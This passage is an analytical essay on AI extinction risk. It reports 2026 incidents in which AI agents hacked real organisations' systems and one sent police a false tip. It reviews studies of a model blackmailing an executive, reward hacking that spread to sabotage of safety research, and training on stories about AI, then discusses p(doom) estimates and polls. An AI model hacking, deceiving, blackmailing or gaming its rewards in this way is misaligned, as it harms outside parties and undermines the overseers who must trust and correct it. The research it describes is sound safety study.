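Anthropic had disclosed similar events a few days before AISI did. Its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking exercises, the first of them in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed. In a later analysis, Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet, which made the model's behaviour more excusable than in the AISI case. In another test, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and the police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

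OpenAI's best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike in Anthropic's cases, the agents gained internet access by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. By September 2026, OpenAI had also published notices about incidents at DSEwiki and RubyGems, and nine shorter reports of misaligned behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues list further incidents at Meta and Google, so the problem isn't limited to one company's training.

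Unlike the trapped executive test, these events connect the first three links of the chain. The agents could attack, behaved harmfully and had access to real targets, usually because people had given them that access. At AISI, agents also began to cooperate. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

The record on the fourth link, the human response, is mixed. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. A careful maintainer and a suspicious stranger prevented the worst outcome, and AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the attack immediately. None of these incidents is evidence about the last link, because a malicious change to a software project is very far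 from a means of killing everyone.

### What this means for loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, before any of these incidents. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. Axios still cited this judgment in September, after the summer's disclosures. The report also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

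The incidents weaken part of the basis for that verdict. Agents have now pursued unauthorised plans over many steps and gained access to systems they were not meant to reach, and both abilities are on the list of what an AI would need. But no agent at AISI tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems, and staff were able to end the runs. Mythos 5 could persist against one maintainer for as long as its operators kept it running. To cause a loss of control, it would have had to keep going after they decided to stop it.

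## Whether stories about murderous AI shape how models behave

Language models learn from human writing, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that turn on their makers. A model trained on *R.U.R.*, summaries of *The Terminator* and many essays about AIs that destroy humanity to make paperclips may behave badly because the AIs in those texts do. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

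### Continuing the story

A model learns to imitate many kinds of character by learning to continue human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the assistant people talk to is one of these characters. Later training makes the character helpful and polite, but the model still assembles it from the people and machines in its training text. The model soon learns that the assistant is an AI, so fictional AIs become relevant examples of how an AI behaves. Many of them are bad role models, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

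In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to explain how it differed from other assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning, which said that it should not reveal its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as "making paperclips" and planning to hide it. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Anthropic's later training encouraged such a goal, so it probably came from texts about Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. The example shows that the model draws on such texts when it portrays a scheming AI. It isn't evidence that the model was scheming, because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal.

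### Varying what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model was small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on that text after a filter removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. The artificial documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

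The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between a successor with the developers' goals and one that served the model's own goals while appearing obedient. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. The table shows results on those questions before and after the training that turned the models into assistants.

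| Text about AI | Misaligned answers before later training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad AIs throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad AIs only at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Extra good AIs throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Extra good AIs only at the end | 1% | 14% |

Text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions with no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the effect remained after later training. The gap between the ordinary model and the one given text about good AIs throughout was 36 percentage points before that training and 22 to 29 after it, depending on the prompt. But the later training was a lenient test, because its safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, not with AIs that deceive people or seek power, and it included no reinforcement learning.

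The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean it had no clear leaning. Concentrating the bad examples at the end of training did produce a clear leaning, with a score of 74%. But novels and films are scattered through a real model's training data, and in the experiment, spreading the bad examples throughout training raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on questions without matching documents. After later training, the model given bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one.

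Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, but they can't fully explain the result. They could do only one training run for each condition, so the result may be partly due to chance. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text contributes to misalignment, since it gave fewer misaligned answers both before and after later training.

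Fiction also had less effect than the term "self-fulfilling" might suggest. The team tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than the documents that resembled the test. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about shutdown.

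### Anthropic's account of the blackmail

Anthropic has used the same idea to explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in its tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three causes. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded the wrong thing, the bad behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have missed situations of this kind, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from text. The paper concludes that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which it had no tools to act with. On this explanation, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it expected an AI character to act.

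In one experiment, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than as "Claude", the character its safety training had shaped. In other experiments, researchers trained models on stories about admirable AIs that had nothing to do with blackmail. A large set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

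Training on reasons also worked better than training on good behaviour alone. Examples in which the AI declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient set, users described their own ethical problems and the AI gave careful advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times its size in which the AI itself faced the dilemmas.

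These results show that Anthropic can change the behaviour with text, but they are weaker evidence that science fiction caused it. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction the most likely source of the model's expectations about AI, but nobody has trained a Claude without it to see whether the blackmail disappears. Claude could have learned the same behaviour from ordinary thrillers about cornered people. Advice about human dilemmas also worked so well as a remedy that we can't assume a successful remedy resembles the cause. Anthropic was less guarded in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

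The case against rewards as the cause is also incomplete. It rests partly on the finding that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the experiment used only training tasks that targeted harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether rewards for finishing other work had made behaviour worse.

### Rewards and examples can outweigh reading

OpenAI tried the approach of Tice and colleagues on a stronger model and mostly failed to reproduce the benefit. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either good or bad AIs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the two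 kinds of document usually gave similar results, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad AIs behaved better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference on average.

One exception was a blackmail test much like Anthropic's, in which the model trained on documents about good AIs did behave better. So stories may matter most in situations that resemble a story. OpenAI also found that training on either kind of document sometimes improved behaviour compared with training on neither, perhaps because the documents made the model more sensitive to misconduct in general.

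An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later examples can override what a model has read. A model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules when they choose ships for trading voyages. It then saw 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the samples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. This weakens both the fear that stories about murderous AI will make models dangerous and the hope that stories about kind AI will make them safe, since a few later examples or rewards might override either kind of story.

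Rewards for task success can produce broad misconduct even when the training material contains no stories about villains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the essay by Marks and colleagues, describes how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training prevented this, because cheating on request doesn't imply a malicious character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character also removed the wider misconduct. It therefore seems that rewards taught the model to cheat, and that associations it had learned from text led from cheating to the wider misconduct.

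Mythos 5 attacked a software project as a means of finishing its task, which fits an explanation based on rewards better than one based on stories. Anthropic had also been using its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, long before the attack. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that they did not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

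### Which characters a model copies

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models picked up habits from stories that contained only people, which challenges the simple hypothesis that models copy fictional AIs because they are AIs too. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, including 100 in which a helpful person responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

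The model was much more likely to copy characters whose manner resembled its own. When the stories gave one odd habit to helpful characters and another to dismissive ones, it adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If this holds for fictional AIs, the Terminator should have little influence on a polite assistant, and a courteous machine that turns on users who threaten it should have much more. Filtering killer robots out of the training data would also leave in human characters that a model might copy. But the researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated dose of these stories, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect of a few scattered stories in ordinary training.

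### A prediction that helps itself come true

A story about a harmful AI can become partly true if a model learns the harmful aim from it, even if the story had little evidence behind it when it was written. A model trained on many texts predicting that AIs will resist shutdown may resist shutdown in a test because it reproduces the behavior they describe. Someone who then cites the test as confirmation of the texts is partly counting the same evidence twice. Claude's secret paperclip goal, for instance, is almost no evidence for instrumental convergence, though it is good evidence that people have written a lot about paperclips.

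The two explanations predict different behavior in more capable systems. Developers could use better training examples to correct a habit learned from fiction. But if resisting shutdown is useful for most goals, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued, a capable agent could discover this for itself, however kind the AIs in its training text were. Current experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes, and both could be true of the same model.

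The effect of stories also falls far short of extinction. Tice and colleagues measured which of two answers small models picked, and those models were too weak to carry out a plan. Anthropic's blackmail tests used more capable models, but its *Teaching Claude why* states that models aren't yet capable enough for such failures to pose catastrophic risks. Stories can lead a model to act like a villain without giving it the means to kill everyone, such as control of a weapons factory or a way to reach people on remote islands. Stories might also matter less in future if longer reinforcement learning gives models goals that don't belong to any character, though Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it will.

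### Whether to filter the stories out

Filtering would change what developers train a model on, and people could still write and read about dangerous AI. The main argument for it is that, on its own, it lowered misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, while scores on general ability tests fell by only about one percentage point, compared with two to four for adding good examples. It could also keep practical information from models. Tice and colleagues note that a model trained on detailed accounts of how researchers monitor AI reasoning might work out when someone is watching.

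But adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering did. Filtering the data as well made almost no difference after later training, with 11% of answers misaligned compared with 12% without filtering. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, whereas filtered data may never show an AI facing that choice. Developers also want models to help with safety research, which is difficult if the training data leaves out how AI can fail.

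Broad filters are also imprecise. The experiment's filter discarded any document that mentioned Skynet, HAL 9000 or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also removed a report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. On present evidence, developers have little reason to remove everything about dangerous AI. The case is stronger for a narrow filter that removes instructions for evading oversight, because training a model on examples of well-behaved AI does not remove its knowledge of those instructions.

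## The September 2026 warnings and the probabilities behind them

Experiments test one or two of the five links in the chain, but an estimate of the probability of extinction must cover all five. In September 2026, one such estimate reached a huge audience.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. As Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they must win the race because no rival would be as careful.

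Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that senior staff tended to be more worried than junior staff. The Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed all three statements and called them scary but impossible to validate.

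Coxon also told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). For more than a decade, writers on AI risk had asked people not to make that comparison.

### Reach and reaction

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. View counts can overstate the number of people reached, because one person can view a post many times.

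Earlier resignations with a similar message drew far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes and were ready to hear bad news about the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people repeat it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

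Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen later called for mandatory safeguards and testing, as Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

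Some people took Hubinger's post for a blunder and others for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios answered that its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months, and that they sounded increasingly frightened. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, had also given odds of 10 to 20% after leaving Google, when he no longer had an employer's products to promote. Both are decent evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong about probabilities.

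The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the warnings are sincere but thinks they are wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the alarm is really about one narrow kind of set-up, in which an agent runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks, and asks a model with its safeguards removed what to do next. He says companies could stop building such agents and lose almost nothing, and he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

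His description fits the summer's incidents well, including the one at UK AISI, where staff had switched off the filters against hacking. His claim about cost is harder to accept, because an agent is worth paying for largely because it can work for a long time without supervision. His proposal also doesn't address Coxon's main worry, which is about systems that improve themselves rather than today's hacking agents.

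### The statement of 2023

A far more eminent group had warned of extinction three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, including Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

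The sentence contained no probability, date or mechanism, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree that it deserved attention. Hubinger committed himself to much more by naming the outcome, giving a minimum probability and setting a deadline.

Critics raised much the same objections in 2023 as in 2026. They said that such warnings made the companies' products look more powerful than they were, that the signatories kept building AI anyway, and that talk of extinction distracted people from harms already happening. They could also point to missed predictions, such as those about self-driving cars. By 2026 Marks could answer with the summer's break-ins at real companies, evidence the 2023 signatories didn't have.

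### What the public thinks

Public First, a London firm, asked American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival.

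Two earlier polls serve as a baseline. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents one for The Argument.

| Date | Who answered | What they agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
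| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Adults nationwide | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The table doesn't show a trend in fear of extinction, although the figures halve over the winter and then more than double. It takes less conviction to see a "moderate risk" than to call extinction likely, and less still to be somewhat concerned. The gap between the two older polls is harder to explain because both asked about likelihood, but they sampled different groups, and small changes in wording can change the answers of people who have never thought much about a question.

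YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even so, 60% of Trump's voters told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

At least before the September warnings, the belief that extinction was likely had little effect on people's politics. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Perhaps they didn't quite mean it, or didn't think voting could help. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

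Support for caution is broader than belief in extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held this view. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. Someone who worries only about jobs or fraud can hold all of these opinions.

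### What a p(doom) measures

AI researchers call a personal estimate like Hubinger's a p(doom). Doom has no agreed definition. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, and Musk has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily involve any deaths.

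Hubinger's figure is more precise than most, because he spoke of all humans and of ten years. It is also very high. Greenblatt guessed that extinction would follow about a quarter of AI takeovers. Leaving aside extinction by other routes, the two figures fit together only if

P(takeover) = P(extinction) / P(extinction after takeover) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40

So Hubinger might think a takeover within the decade is almost as likely as not. He might instead think a takeover would usually kill everyone, or he might have used "all humans" loosely in a short post.

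Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and then "most people could die". He gave no figure for how likely people are to build it that way.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asked them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares other answers with the 1,321 from that survey. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The researchers were far from a consensus, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

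Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to end humanity, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error with the invasion of Poland. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Nolan calls its 10% close to Hubinger's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The survey question has no deadline and counts disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to lose power in 2150 and live on in comfort would give it a high probability.

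Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Both surveys are also dated, since the 2022 survey was done before ChatGPT was released and the 2023 survey when few AI agents worked.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why experts disagree about p(doom). He found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Knowing the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may look them up.

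For the other survey, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if developers carried on as they were. In Axios' chart of the results, dangerous capabilities were highest at 21.5%, while cyberattacks and weapons were at 21% and false information was at 12.8%. Catastrophic harm falls far short of extinction, so these figures are some evidence about the early steps towards extinction but very little about whether anyone would survive.

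### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful numbers with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers who took part made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months and then revised them. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

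| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure, however, gives similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Dividing medians is crude, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a great disaster, and much less about whether anyone would survive one.

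In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found no clear relationship between how accurate people were and how much extinction risk they saw. Despite the superforecasters' record, neither they nor the experts were clearly more accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, but it happened in July of that year.

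This weakens the case for the low figure but doesn't support the high one. Someone who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics may still be right that a plague would not reach the islanders. Forecasters with good short-term records hold the full range of views about extinction, so picking the best forecasters doesn't settle the question.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The two right-hand columns are invented variations.

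| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically with advanced abilities, at an affordable cost | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% |
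| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5%** | **1%** | **31%** |

Subtracting 15 percentage points from each of the first five premises cuts the overall probability to a fifth of its original value. Adding 15 points to each raises it to about 17%, and reaching 30% requires adding roughly 25 points to most of them. Few people could explain why they give a premise 40% rather than 25%, yet differences of that size determine whether the result is a risk that governments might tolerate or an emergency. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

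The table is more useful for seeing which evidence matters. AI has improved so quickly since 2021 that the first two premises now look close to certain. If both were 100%, the other four would still multiply to only

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

so progress in AI could by itself no more than double his estimate. Anything beyond that has to come from evidence that alignment is hard or that people would fail to contain a system that went wrong. The total is also a probability of disempowerment. For extinction alone, Greenblatt's guess would cut Carlsmith's 5% to a little over 1%.

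Multiplying probabilities across a long list of premises can make the final estimate too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver imagined six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump even odds at each, which put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his odds at the fourth should rise. Similarly, an AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would have shown that people could not easily stop it. Carlsmith made his later probabilities conditional on the earlier premises for this reason, but it is hard to estimate them as if the earlier surprises had already happened.

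### Why language models answer 10%

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. He asked each model five times at every available reasoning-length setting for a probability, a range, a main cause and a short explanation. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the human answers varied five times as much.

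Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, and he is surely right. In 18% of the explanations the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on them silently. Agreement among many witnesses counts for little if all of them heard the story from the same person. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation r, and the estimates are equally reliable, together they are worth

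n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. The formula applies to human experts as well, since they read one another's work and repeat one another's numbers.

The survey's median for this wording was 5%, so the models weren't simply repeating it. Ten per cent is closer to the figures that newspapers repeat from Hinton and others, and is also a natural round number for something unlikely but serious. The models' explanations may come from the same sources. The main cause given was loss of control in 88% of answers and hardly ever malicious use, which most of Quinnipiac's respondents feared more.

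Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer kept the same best guess but raised the top of their range. A more capable model might identify dangers that a weaker one misses, but it might also have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and asking them the same question. Tice and colleagues' filtered model suggests that this is feasible, though a model that small may not reason well enough about the question for its answer to be useful.

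### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and he included his own estimate of 10 to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion and a count of asteroids. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no such theory, so the probabilities rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more solid than it is.

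They add that nobody can check who is good at judging very rare events. Forecasting contests commonly score people by the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the average extra penalty is

(q − p)²

Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only 0.00008 on average, less than the 0.0001 lost by saying 51% for a fair coin. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still win forecasting contests.

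Waiting to see whether humanity survives won't settle it either. Suppose someone thinks the true risk over the next decade is equally likely to be Hubinger's 10% or 0.1%. If everyone is alive in 2036, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only from 50% to 47%, because survival was the more likely outcome under both estimates. Events along the way, such as failed takeovers or years of well-behaved agents, would be far more informative.

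The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and that any decision implies some view of the odds. Imagine that a year's pause would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs if

p × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 > 10,000,000

or if p is above 1.25%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is an argument against this pause, and the AI experts' 3% is an argument for it. A government that refuses to name any number will still pause or not pause, and so will act as if p were on one side of the line. For a cheaper measure with the same benefit, one that cost 100,000 lives, the line drops to 0.0125%. Both groups would then support it, and their quarrel about the number wouldn't matter.

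Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that the tenth in this example is as much of a guess as p. That uncertainty is a good reason to begin with measures that are justified on almost any estimate, such as independent testing, and to demand better evidence before adopting very costly ones. It is a weaker reason to ignore the probabilities altogether. Axios points out that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. The passenger would also get off if told that nobody knew whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%.

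## The claim that hopes and fears, not evidence, shape these stories

Estimates of extinction risk rest largely on personal judgement, so something other than evidence may be shaping them. For about twenty years, scholars of religion, literature and technology have argued that stories about AI ending humanity reflect the people who tell them more than they reflect machines. They disagree about what the stories reflect. Some see an old religious pattern, others see a fear that accompanies every hope for AI, and a third group blames ideology or money.

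### An old story about the end of the world

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compares ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as the Book of Revelation, with the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon, set up a purified kingdom and give believers new, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to soon free people from bodies that learn slowly and die. They predict that people will copy their minds into machines and live forever, and that powerful computers will bring back the dead as simulations. Geraci thinks writers of this kind borrow their plot from the religious texts, though most of them reject God.

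Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that in Revelation Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the earth is destroyed and a new Jerusalem replaces it. Similarly, some writers on AI expect technology to create a paradise on earth and later overthrow biological life.

Geraci's best evidence that religion matters is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, spiritual power exists in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them. Geraci thinks this tradition helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. He doesn't use it to judge the forecasts, since he wants people to discuss the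 religious content "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

The parallel fits stories of paradise better than stories of extinction. In a book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci himself notes that Hollywood films about the end of the world leave out the better world that apocalyptic believers expect to come after it. Nobody is saved in the paperclip story or in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable either.

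In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) tries to fit the pessimists into the pattern with a six-stage plot: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. But it is the optimists who predict the utopia, and the pessimists expect the plot to stop at the fourth stage. The pattern is also loose enough to fit real dangers, such as asteroid impacts. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is a last-second plan to divert an asteroid.

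### Hopes with fears attached

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
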